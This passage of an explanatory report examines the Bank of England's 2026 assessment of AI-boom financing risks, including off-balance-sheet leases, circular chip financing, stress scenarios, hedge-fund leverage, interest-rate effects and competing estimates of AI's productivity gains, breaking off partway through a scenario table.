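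A technology company that leases a building still has to pay the rent if its AI products sell slowly, so the lease is a lot like a loan. If the lease runs for as long as the debt on the building, the lenders are about as safe as if they had lent to the technology company directly. If the company can leave after five years, the lenders could end up with a huge empty building designed for one purpose. The vehicle that owns the building is also much more indebted than its tenant. With $9 billion of debt on a $10 billion building, a 10% fall in the building's value wipes out the investors' $1 billion.

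The Bank makes the same point about leases and guarantees in general, and adds that these arrangements make it hard to tell who will bear a loss. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found about $3 trillion of such commitments at seven companies. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not started, and more than $2 trillion is guarantees and contracts. The Bank's $4 trillion covers debt as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

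Neither figure is a forecast of losses. A company that has promised to pay $1 billion a year in rent for 15 years gets a data centre in return, and may find another tenant if it doesn't need the space. The totals mostly count future payments at full value, although a payment due in 2040 is a smaller burden than one due tomorrow. At a 6% interest rate, those 15 payments, which add up to $15 billion, are worth about $9.7 billion today. Even so, the commitments limit how fast the hyperscalers could cut their spending if customers were slow to arrive.

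### Circular financing

Circular financing makes it harder to tell how much customers want AI. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it also reports a $6 billion profit. So far, though, it has only spent $4 billion making chips and exchanged them for a stake in a customer.

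The chip maker's stake in the developer may turn out to be worth far more than that. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers' purchases, as carmakers do with car loans. If the developer uses the chips to build a product that people pay for, the original sale was sound. If the product fails, the chip maker loses the value of its stake and its future sales to that customer at the same time, a risk that its sales figures alone would not have shown.

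Guarantees tie chip makers more closely to the loans that fund AI. Makers of AI chips often promise lenders that the chips will keep a minimum resale value, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. If a chip maker guarantees that a batch will be worth at least $4 billion after three years and the batch sells for $1 billion, the chip maker owes the lender $3 billion. Weak demand for AI would lower the price of used chips and reduce the chip maker's sales of new ones at the same time. The debtserious newsletter relayed a report that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI debt for data-centre leases.

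The European Central Bank also warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The Bank of England adds that revenue forecasts may include circular deals, so investors who use them to judge a company's debt could be counting the same money twice.

### Long loans and short-lived chips

A delay reduces the return on chips far more than the return on buildings, because chips have shorter useful lives. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips that can earn $3 billion a year for five years, or $15 billion in total. If customers arrive two years late, the chips earn only $9 billion in their remaining three years, which doesn't cover their cost even before interest. A building that lasts 30 years would lose only a fifteenth of its useful life to the same delay.

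Most of the debt so far has paid for data centre buildings and their power and cooling equipment. This debt typically runs for more than ten years, which suits pension funds and insurers. The Bank points out that even the buildings may not last as long as planned, because a data centre becomes outdated if it can't support the newest chips.

JP Morgan estimates that chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. If a company takes out a ten-year loan for chips that last five years, and repays it in equal instalments, it still owes half the money when the chips need replacing. If it issues an ordinary ten-year bond, which is repaid in full at the end, it still owes the whole sum. Either way, it has to borrow again to buy new chips. Lenders could avoid this by offering shorter loans, but the Bank of England says most credit investors prefer longer ones.

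### The Bank's July scenario

The Bank of England's July report describes a scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. Markets fall first in the United States, where share prices drop by 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time.

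UK GDP would fall by 2.2 percentage points, or about £66 billion a year in a £3 trillion economy. The Bank attributes about 36% of this (0.8 points) to share prices and about 50% (1.1 points) to credit spreads, which leaves 0.3 points for everything else.

Credit has a larger effect than shares partly because few large AI companies are listed in London. Suppose a British bakery chain with no connection to AI has to renew a £10 million loan. If its interest rate rises from 6% by the full 3.5 percentage points, its annual interest goes from £600,000 to £950,000. It may put off opening new shops or stop hiring, and so may thousands of other companies.

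The Bank compared the damage an AI slump would do to the economy with the recessions in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which calculate how much banks would lose and whether they could keep lending. It did not run a new test of every lender. The earlier scenarios were severe enough to cover the effects of an AI slump, and British banks had come through both. British households and companies also entered 2026 with fairly low debts by historical standards, so fewer would default.

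This is good evidence that banks would survive an ordinary recession caused by AI, but weaker evidence that they would survive an unusual one. Two shocks that reduce GDP by the same amount can hit different lenders. A bank that had lent heavily to hedge funds or data-centre developers could lose more in an AI slump than in a worse recession that mainly hurt homeowners. The stress tests allow for some of this. Bailey told MPs in July that the tests assume banks' deals to pass risk to outside investors don't work properly.

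The scenario also assumed that investors could still buy and sell British and American government bonds without difficulty, even as public debt rose relative to GDP. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been "more significant" if the bond markets had come under pressure, so the 2.2 points are not a worst case. The Bank did not say how likely the scenario was.

Members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned Bailey and three other FPC members about the report on 14 July (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Bobby Dean MP asked whether an AI bubble would be like the dot-com bubble or worse. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC and a former trader, thought the comparison worked well for high prices and the dominance of a few companies, but said it wasn't clear that this was a bubble, because AI companies' earnings had been very strong.

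Dean then cited a JP Morgan estimate that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a reasonable return, and asked whether shortages of power and water made that impossible. Blyth said it was not impossible, but that power, cooling and planning permission were all risks. He was more concerned about the switch to debt and about investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares. When Dean asked whether the bubble was closer to bursting than a year earlier, Blyth said this was hard to predict, but borrowing would make the damage worse if it burst.

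Bailey agreed that a crash elsewhere would "wash over" Britain, and said interest rates might change in response. A cut in Bank Rate would reduce the harm to borrowers like the bakery chain, though the MPC would have less freedom to cut if high energy prices were keeping inflation up.

### How a fall could feed on itself

Share prices can fall further than the news justifies when people have bought with borrowed money. A hedge fund with £20 million of its own might borrow £80 million from a bank that lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If its £100 million of shares lose 10%, the fund still owes £80 million, so it has only £10 million of its own left and can hold only £50 million of shares. It has to sell £40 million of its remaining £90 million. If other funds own the same shares, their selling pushes prices down again.

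The Bank found in July that hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trading had risen by around 40% in a year, to a record. Their holdings had also become more concentrated, particularly in chip makers. In the United States, hedge fund borrowing reached its highest level since records began in 2013, according to Yicai, and a few funds accounted for much of it.

Small investors can produce a similar effect through leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of the market's daily return. A fund that promises double the return holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If shares fall by 10%, it holds $180 and its investors have $80 left. To keep the ratio at two, it needs to hold $160, so it sells $20 of shares that day. For the same reason, it has to buy shares after a rise, which helps to drive booms.

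These funds held around $200 billion in the United States, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. If all $200 billion were investors' money in funds that promise double returns, a 5% fall in one day would make them sell about $20 billion of shares. That is small compared with the whole market, but the sales would happen all at once and many would be of AI companies' shares. The Bank says similar trading made a sell-off in the summer of 2024 much more volatile.

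Losses on shares can also spread to government bonds, because some of the same hedge funds trade both. A fund that needs cash quickly sells whatever it can, and government bonds are usually the easiest to sell. Bailey told the committee that some of the biggest moves in British government bonds in 2025 came when lenders in other markets were asking funds for more money.

Hedge funds buy many of these bonds with short-term loans called repos, using the bonds as security. A lender can protect itself with a "haircut", which means lending less than the bonds are worth. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs £2 million of its own money to buy £100 million of bonds. Many of these loans have no haircut, so the fund needs none of its own money and can borrow almost without limit. Lenders tend to ask for more security only when markets become volatile, which is when funds find it hardest to provide.

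The Bank has considered setting a minimum haircut. Yuan Yang MP asked about the industry's argument that a minimum would raise the government's borrowing costs and make its bonds harder to trade. Blyth, who used to borrow this way, called it "a very effective lobbying argument" and said he would have used it too. He thought the main effect would be slightly lower returns for hedge funds. Yang suggested neither side had much quantitative evidence. The Bank was still considering the responses to its proposals.

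The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether a sudden fall in shares could stop the government bond market from working. Bailey said the market had stayed resilient through the year's shocks. He added that the Bank had once had to intervene and now had many more tools for doing so, but he did not say how likely another intervention was.

Banks could lose money even if the first losses fall on hedge funds and private lenders, because they have lent to many of them. Randall Kroszner, another external FPC member, told MPs that "the risks always go back to the bank balance sheets". EconoTimes reported that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and funds involved in financing AI. This includes lending to big technology companies and electricity suppliers that could probably repay it even if the gains from AI fell short.

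### The link to public debt

Governments have a stake in AI's success even if they own no AI shares, because faster growth makes their debts easier to manage. The size of this benefit depends on the primary surplus, which is a government's tax and other income minus its spending on everything except interest.

Call government debt d, as a share of GDP, the interest rate on it r, and the growth rate of GDP g, including inflation. Over a year, interest multiplies the debt by (1 + r) and growth multiplies GDP by (1 + g). If the government runs a primary surplus of s, also as a share of GDP, the new debt ratio is:

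d × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − s

For the ratio to stay at d, the surplus has to be:

s = d × (r − g) / (1 + g)

The table uses debt of 100% of GDP, roughly Britain's level, and an economy of £3 trillion.

| Interest rate | Growth | Surplus needed, % of GDP | Surplus needed, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 4% | 0.5% | £14 billion |
| 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | £29 billion |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.4% | £43 billion |

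If growth falls by half a percentage point, the surplus that the government needs doubles, just as tax revenue is falling short. If lenders also asked for a higher interest rate, the government could end up in the situation shown in the last row. This would happen slowly, because the higher rate applies only to new borrowing and to old debt as it comes due. British government debt takes longer to come due than that of most rich countries, though the Bank says the government has been issuing more short-term bonds.

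Bailey gave MPs a similar calculation for the past. If Britain had grown by about 2.5% a year for the previous 17 years instead of about 1.5%, with the same government policies and shocks, he estimated that public debt would now be about 10 percentage points of GDP lower. He said this would not solve everything but would make for "a very different debate". He called the exercise naive, and it does ignore, among other things, that governments with more revenue often spend it.

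The FPC pointed out in September that lower expectations of AI could affect both AI shares and government bonds. Investors who are frightened of shares usually buy government bonds, which lowers yields and makes government borrowing cheaper. That could happen after an AI crash too, especially because companies building fewer data centres would need less of the world's savings. The Bank is concerned that heavily indebted governments may not benefit if the same bad news makes people doubt those governments' growth forecasts.

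AI can also put pressure on public finances while the boom continues. Spending on data centres competes with government borrowing for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates (r in the formula), possibly years before growth (g) rises, if it rises at all.

### What had changed by November

The Bank of England published its next *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November, after two months of large swings in AI shares. The main change was its description of AI financing, which it now called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It said this was linking more parts of the financial system, so that stress in one was increasingly likely to spread to another.

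| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | More in the first half than in all of 2025 | Over $305 billion expected for the year |
| Commitments outside the balance sheet | Growing | Over $4 trillion, including ordinary debt |
| Effect on other borrowers | Little evidence that they were losing out | May be raising real interest rates worldwide |
| Credit spreads | Low for most companies | Wider for lower-rated AI borrowers |
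| British financial system | Resilient | Resilient |

Part of the increase comes from counting SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler in the November figures, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. But one extra company can't explain the change in credit spreads. Riskier AI companies were paying more to borrow, which means some lenders had started to separate likely winners from likely losers.

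Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expects hyperscalers' bonds to make up about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance in 2026. With chip makers and data-centre operators included, AI companies are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects their financing needs to grow again in 2027.

Markets had meanwhile provided a small test of the July scenario. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, then recovered part of it. The Bank found that some hedge funds had cut their borrowing and made the falls worse, as it had feared, but that other markets were little affected. Hedge funds also added to a rise in French government borrowing costs, again with little effect on British bonds.

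This supports the Bank's view that the system is resilient, but only modestly, because these falls were brief and a company can get through one bad week without having to renew its loans. In the July scenario, shares fall for a year and a half, by which time many more companies would need to borrow again at the higher rates. The scenario also assumed that bond markets would keep working, but government bond yields had risen further since July, leaving those markets less able to absorb bad news.

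The largest gap in the evidence is in private markets, where lenders publish little about their loans. The Bank has been running an exercise with the main private lenders and investors to see how they would behave in a severe downturn. Kroszner told MPs that it was an important first step but that the Bank still did not have all the data. The Bank plans to give an update in early 2027 and publish the full results in the second quarter. It forecasts that AI companies will have borrowed considerably more by then.

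## How can the Bank be hopeful about AI and wary of AI shares?

The Bank of England is hopeful about what AI could do for the economy but worried about how much investors have paid for a share of the profits. These views are consistent because AI could succeed while AI shares fall, and the Bank held both between October 2025 and November 2026. But its warnings came without a probability or a date, which makes it hard to tell whether they were right.

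### What the Bank said from October 2025 to November 2026

The FPC judged that the risk of a sharp market fall had increased, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). The five largest companies made up almost 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in the previous 50 years. Compared with past profits, American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Their prices looked less extreme compared with expected profits, at 25 times analysts' forecasts for the next year.

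The committee thought AI shares could also do better than expected. The risks it listed for them included disappointing models, slow adoption, stronger competition, shortages of power or data, and scientific breakthroughs. If developers learned to run powerful models on far less equipment, for example, AI would become cheaper and probably more useful, but companies that had expected to sell the equipment would lose business.

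A month later, Bailey said AI was "more likely than not" to be the next big source of productivity growth. He added that there could also be a bubble, because markets were pricing in uncertain future returns. "Those two things are not inconsistent," he said (Schomberg, Milliken and colleagues, 2025, *BoE's Bailey*).

In *The world today* (2026), Bailey told a conference in Saudi Arabia in February that markets had stayed calm partly because investors feared missing out. Investors justified this by arguing that "this time is different", for instance because of AI's expected effect on productivity, and he saw a risk of complacency. Bailey also expects AI to raise productivity, but his optimism depends on AI being like steam and electricity, which took a long time to pay off. He called himself a "realistic optimist" and said people had so far made more progress using AI for well-defined tasks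 than for more ambitious goals.

He developed the historical argument in Sheffield in May. In July the FPC added AI to its older worries about share prices, public debt and risky corporate lending, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026). At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20 finance ministers as head of the Financial Stability Board. He called the pricing of AI investments "stretched" and warned that heavy borrowing could "amplify a future market correction", according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*. He also worried that one large shock, or several together, could expose many weaknesses at once.

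The emphasis on borrowing was new. The FPC had not listed AI companies' debt among its concerns in October 2025, when the hyperscalers were still paying for most of their investment themselves. To its credit, the Bank changed its warning as the companies changed how they raised money.

Bailey sounded more cheerful in the weeks after his BBC interview of 1 October 2026. On 16 October he said the British economy had been more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment, according to Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026). In his Zurich lecture on 9 November he said this investment was supporting activity in business services, though EconoTimes noted that he gave no estimate of the amount. Investment Week's *BoE’s Bailey* (2026) summarised his view as AI "already starting to benefit the UK economy".

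Bailey warned in that lecture that AI's returns might come late or disappoint. He also saw a financial risk if the public lost trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He did not say that a bubble had formed, and said that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science."

### Spending now and productivity later

The cheerful remarks don't contradict the caution about a slow payoff, because they are about spending on AI, not what businesses gain by using it. Suppose a company spends £100 million on a data centre in Wales. The builders, electricians and software consultants who work on it earn money straight away and spend some of that money in local shops. This adds to demand even if the data centre later stands empty. Productivity rises only when, say, an insurer uses the computers there to settle more claims with the same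 staff, which may take several years.

Neither effect shows who will make a profit. The builders get paid whether or not the data centre makes money, and a price war could pass the gains from AI to the insurer and its customers.

In its November *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank of England tried to measure the spending effect. Its staff added up the output of software publishing, computer programming and consultancy, and information services, then adjusted for the growth these industries would normally have had. They estimated that new AI-related activity accounted for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026. The Bank expected GDP to grow by about 2.2% over the year to the fourth quarter. If AI's share stays the same, it will account for about 0.4 percentage points of that growth, at least twice the 0.1 to 0.2 points a year that the Bank attributes to higher productivity.

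The 0.4-point figure could be too high, because these industries do plenty of work unrelated to AI and some of their programmers would have worked on other projects without it. It could also be too low, because it leaves out builders and other suppliers, as well as British exports to countries where AI investment has raised demand. The Bank drew only the broad conclusion that AI has mainly boosted demand so far and that gains in supply may follow.

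Some of this growth depends on investors' optimism. Companies can spend so much on AI because shareholders and lenders expect large profits. If they changed their minds, the spending would fall and Britain would lose some of the support that Bailey described. Strong growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that investors are right about AI, because their optimism is partly responsible for it.

### What AI means for interest rates

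On 5 November 2026 the MPC raised Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, the first increase in more than three years. Eight members voted for it, and the ninth wanted 4.25%. The main reason was energy prices. Inflation had reached 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to rise to about 5% by mid-2027 as the conflict in the Middle East pushed up fuel and household bills.

The strength of the economy added to the case for a higher rate. In July the MPC had expected weak demand to keep the energy shock from spreading, by making it hard for companies to raise prices and for workers to win higher pay. Demand then turned out stronger. The Bank called this "good news", but said it "adds to the risk that higher energy prices affect other prices", as quoted in Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). AI investment was one source of that strength, so it was indirectly a small part of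 the case. The MPC did not suggest that it would have left the rate alone without that investment.

A rule of thumb from the economist John Taylor helps to separate AI's effects on interest rates:

Interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is how far output is above or below the level the economy can sustain without adding to inflation. The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that would keep output at that level and inflation on target. Bank staff publish results from a similar rule that ignores energy prices, though the MPC doesn't follow that rule mechanically.

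The table applies the rule to an imaginary economy that starts with output 1% below its sustainable level, which is the Bank's estimate for Britain. Inflation and the neutral rate stay constant.

| Stage | Output | Sustainable output | Output gap | Interest rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 99.0 | 100.0 | −1.0% | – |
| Companies spend on AI | 99.4 | 100.0 | −0.6% | +0.2 points |
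| AI raises productivity by 1% | 99.4 | 101.0 | −1.6% | −0.3 points |
| Households and firms spend the extra income | 100.4 | 101.0 | −0.6% | +0.2 points |

Spending on AI raises the interest rate a little at first. Higher productivity then lets the central bank cut it, because the economy can produce more than people are buying. Once spending catches up, the reason for the lower rate disappears. If people expect AI to make them richer and start spending early, the period of lower rates may never come.

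Successful AI could also raise the neutral rate. Companies with more profitable projects want to borrow more, and people who expect higher incomes may save less. The FPC said in November that AI investment may already be contributing to higher real interest rates around the world. A productivity boom could therefore raise both borrowers' interest rates and their incomes.

The MPC has not built such a boom into its main forecast. It assumes that productivity growth will fall back towards 1% a year, but sees a growing chance that AI will lift it higher. If the economy's capacity grew half a percentage point a year faster than the MPC assumed, after three years the economy could produce about 1.5% more than it expected. The MPC would probably have kept interest rates too high, and fewer people would have jobs as a result. If it counted on gains that never came, it would set rates too low and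 inflation would stay above target. The gains so far are modest, so waiting for more evidence seems sensible.

AI is also making some imports more expensive. Strong demand for memory chips and similar products has raised export prices in China and other Asian economies, and the Bank thinks this has probably contributed to a small rise in British goods inflation. This leaves less room for other prices to rise if the MPC is to keep inflation at 2%. Suppose imported goods make up a fifth of what households buy. Other prices can then rise by 2.5% a year if import prices don't change, but by only 2% if import prices rise by 2%.

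A crash in AI shares would instead push interest rates down. According to Schomberg and colleagues, Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, said in November 2025 that a burst bubble would tighten financial conditions and weaken global demand, which would affect Britain. Weaker demand would reduce British inflation, so the MPC could set a lower rate than it otherwise would, though high energy prices could limit the reduction.

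Interest rates in turn affect AI shares. British government bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026 mainly because investors expected a higher Bank Rate, which the FPC attributed to energy prices and resilient growth, according to the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report*. Higher yields reduce what future profits are worth today, as in the earlier valuation example. Heavy AI spending can therefore support the economy but also lower AI share prices by helping to keep interest rates high.

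### Warnings while prices rose

Anyone who sold their shares after the FPC's first warning would have missed further gains. The S&P 500 rose by about 10% between December 2025 and July 2026, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 97% in the first half of the year. The chip index would have had to fall by 49% to return to its January level.

Prices then became much less steady. On 5 November the S&P 500 was down about 3% by mid-afternoon in London, at roughly 7,450, according to the market prices beside Financial News' *Energy bills push Bank of England to 8-1 rate rise* (2026). Nvidia and the wider Nasdaq Composite also fell steeply that month, though Morningstar reported a partial rebound. CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November stability report, says AI shares still looked expensive after the falls.

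Whether these falls vindicate the Bank depends on the starting date. Nvidia's shares had a sharp correction from the October peak. But the S&P 500 was at about 6,700 when the FPC gave its warning in October 2025, and it was still around 11% higher than that after the fall on 5 November.

The Bank's defence is that the FPC judges whether the financial system could cope with a fall in share prices and doesn't forecast them. This is mostly fair. In October 2025 the committee said there were upside as well as downside risks to share prices, and its decision was about bank capital. It wasn't advising investors when to sell. But the defence doesn't cover two of the committee's statements, either of which could be wrong. The committee called share prices "stretched", which is a judgement about prices, and said the risk of a sharp correction "has increased", which is a claim about probability.

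A claim about probability is hard to check against a single year. Suppose the chance of a crash is normally 10% a year, and the FPC believes it has risen to 20%. A year without a crash is 80% likely if the committee is right and 90% likely if it is wrong, so a quiet year is only weak evidence against its view. Five quiet years have about a 33% chance at the higher risk, compared with 59% at the normal risk. A crash in the first year wouldn't prove much either, because there was a 10% chance of one even at the normal risk.

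Profits would be better evidence of whether the warning was right, because the FPC was worried that share prices depended on very high future profits. If profits grow much faster than share prices for several years, shares will become cheaper relative to earnings without a crash, and the committee will have been too pessimistic about valuations. For example, if prices rose by 10% and expected profits by 30%, the S&P 500 would fall from 25 times expected profits to about 21. Strong earnings had made shares cheaper relative to profits by July 2026, but the Bank's measures still showed an unusually small reward for owning shares.

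The FPC also warned that a fall in shares could spread and make credit more expensive in Britain. The November falls were a mild test of this, and they had little effect on other markets. If much larger falls also did little damage elsewhere, the committee would have overestimated the danger. The committee would have been too confident about British banks if a moderate fall caused one to fail.

Researchers could also check whether large falls in share prices were more common after FPC warnings than when the committee was less worried. If they were equally common, the warnings would contain no useful information about markets. But the FPC has existed only since the early 2010s, and there have been few large falls in that time. It has also repeated its concerns about high share prices so often since October 2025 that almost any fall would have followed a warning. The warnings would be easier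 to test if they included rough probabilities, such as a one-in-four chance that shares fall by 30% within two years. Any one estimate could still be wrong, but outsiders could eventually compare a series of them with what happened.

### What the Bank did about the risk

The FPC's best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, which it kept at 2% in October 2025 and again in September 2026. To see how it works, take a bank with £100 billion of British loans that must hold capital worth 12% of them, including 2% for the buffer. It has £12 billion of capital. If it loses £2 billion on bad loans, it has £10 billion left against £98 billion of loans. At 12%, that is enough to support only about £83 billion of lending, so the bank has to cut back or raise more capital. If the FPC releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 10%, or £9.8 billion, and the bank can carry on lending. (Real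 requirements give risky loans more weight than safe ones.)

The FPC warned of growing danger for a year but left the buffer unchanged. It sets the buffer according to possible losses on lending in Britain, and much of the AI boom's financing comes from bond investors and funds elsewhere. A higher buffer wouldn't have stopped an American pension fund from buying a hyperscaler's bonds, though it might have made loans to British households and companies more expensive. In October 2025 the committee found that British borrowers were resilient overall and that the major banks had capital equal to 14.5% of their risk-weighted assets. It considers a buffer of about 2% neutral, and releasing it would give banks room to keep lending after an AI crash.

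The greater danger for Britain is that losses on AI shares force hedge funds to sell government bonds. The Bank proposed ways to strengthen the government bond market in a discussion paper that the FPC welcomed in October 2025. Besides minimum haircuts, the Bank suggested sending more of the short-term loans backed by these bonds through a central clearing house. The clearing house stands between borrower and lender and takes security from both, so one firm's failure is less likely to cause losses for others. In July 2026 the Bank was still considering responses on haircuts, which is slow given how quickly AI companies' borrowing has grown.

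Much of the rest of the Bank's response is research and monitoring. It modelled an AI crash for its July report and is running an exercise with private lenders. The MPC says it will keep watching how AI affects productivity and review its 1% growth assumption as new data arrive. CFi.CN reports that regulators will focus on how well the financial system would hold up if investors turned against AI. This work should help the Bank notice trouble sooner, but it doesn't itself reduce hedge funds' borrowing.

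The Bank's latest decision on capital is harder to reconcile with its warnings. In November the FPC said it had become more likely that several weaknesses would cause losses at the same time. It had also completed a review of how much capital banks need, which it expects to support sustainable growth, and CFi.CN reports that the Bank plans to lower the requirements for some domestic banks. A lower requirement could be reasonable for a small lender that mainly offers British mortgages, since it may have little direct exposure to AI. But in the Bank's July scenario, an AI crash affected Britain mostly through more expensive credit and a weaker economy, which would hurt mortgage borrowers too.

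## Do other forecasters and central banks agree with the Bank?

The Bank for International Settlements and many economists agree with the Bank of England that AI could raise productivity a lot but that the timing is uncertain. Forecasters disagree much more about the size of the gains. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% a year to growth over the next decade. Many of the lower and middle forecasts use the same short formula, so most of the gap between those forecasts comes from different values for a few inputs.

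### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the best-known version of the formula in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*:

Gain in total factor productivity = share of work AI can do × share of that work worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

The formula relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of spending and AI makes it 50% cheaper, productivity rises by about 1%.

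| Input | Acemoglu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do | 19.9% | Ratings of American job tasks, 2023 |
| Share of that worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision, 2024 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | Early experiments with writers and customer-service staff |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Industry data |

The first two figures multiply to 4.6% of all work. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of that work, so a 27% saving on labour gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. A later version of the paper gave 0.66% as the upper limit.

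GDP would rise by more, because companies would also invest in equipment to use with AI. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate of the increase in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. The American economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so AI would add as much to GDP in ten years as the economy normally adds in four to six months.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The early experiments covered work that is easy to learn and easy to mark, such as answering routine customer questions. AI may save less on work that depends on context and has no clear right answer, so he lowered the estimate to under 0.55% in an early draft.

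Critics attacked the result as soon as it appeared. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a Marginal Revolution blog post about the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), said a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objected that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but left out the most important ways AI could affect it.

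That objection is fair, because the formula counts only savings on work people already do. If AI helped chemists discover a battery material that nobody would otherwise have found, the benefit wouldn't appear in any of the four inputs. Bailey thinks the largest gains from new technology usually come from new products, and if he is right, the formula will miss most of those gains.

### How the inputs have aged

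*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) has the best recent figures for comparison. The paper, from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, uses the same kind of formula for the United States, with data up to mid-2026.

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work AI can do, 19.9%, now looks low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were already using AI significantly for tasks that make up 14% of American work. For 2030 they consider values between 20% and 50%, with an eventual limit of 62%, the share of Americans who work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The 14% comes only from records of Claude use, so it is only a rough guide to AI use in general.

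This input also depends on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which follows Acemoglu's method, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its activities. A small improvement in the technology could push many jobs past that threshold and raise the total a lot.

The 23% figure for work worth automating came from computer vision, where a company may have to install cameras and train a system for one purpose. A chatbot costs much less to try. The price of processing a given amount of text also fell by 41% between March and August 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026).

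But businesses use AI for much less work than they profitably could. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used it about 10% of the time they did a suitable task. If suitable tasks make up 14% of all work, AI was used for 1.4% of all work, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected within ten years. AI use had therefore reached about 30% of his forecast in its first two years or so, which suggests that he was too cautious unless adoption slows.

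His estimate of 27% savings in labour costs is still within the range of the evidence, though near the bottom. The savings Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 are equivalent to costs falling by 26% to 36%. The difference in labour's share hardly matters, since they use 60% and he uses 57%.

With these newer inputs, the formula implies that AI had already raised American total factor productivity by 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026, a third to a half of what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. British firms report a similar gain of 0.5%, but in output per worker rather than total factor productivity. Acemoglu's estimate will probably prove too low, but the gains so far are small enough that it was a reasonable forecast to make in 2024.

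### Where the higher estimates come from

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's, by changing two of his inputs. It drops the 23%, so all the work AI can do counts as worth automating. It also replaces the 27% saving with a 175% productivity boost, which is based on experiments with consultants, analysts and managers and assumes that models keep improving. The calculation is then 19.9% × 175% × 57%.

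The second change makes the result too high, because a productivity boost is not the same as a cost saving. Someone who wrote ten reports a week and gets a 175% boost writes 27.5, so the labour cost of each report falls by 64%, not 175%. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%. A version with logarithms, which suits large changes better, gives about 11%. If only 23% of the work were worth automating, the gain would be between about 1.7% and 2.6%.

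Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published in November 2025, gave a high estimate. It calculated that American labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade if the whole economy used the models of the time. The calculation relied on Claude's own estimates that people's tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without help, and that it had cut the time by about 80%.

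The figure came from an AI company using its own product to judge that product, and it left out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work. Anthropic later allowed for failed tasks and cut the estimate by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure*. When companies' software sent tasks directly to Claude, Claude succeeded at about 60% of those under an hour and 45% of those over five hours. It did much better on long tasks in ordinary chats, where a person could notice a mistake and ask again.

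Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios for 2030 instead of making a single forecast. The table shows their inputs and the gain that the simple formula produces. They express the saving on each task as a logarithm, so the table also gives the equivalent fall in cost.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
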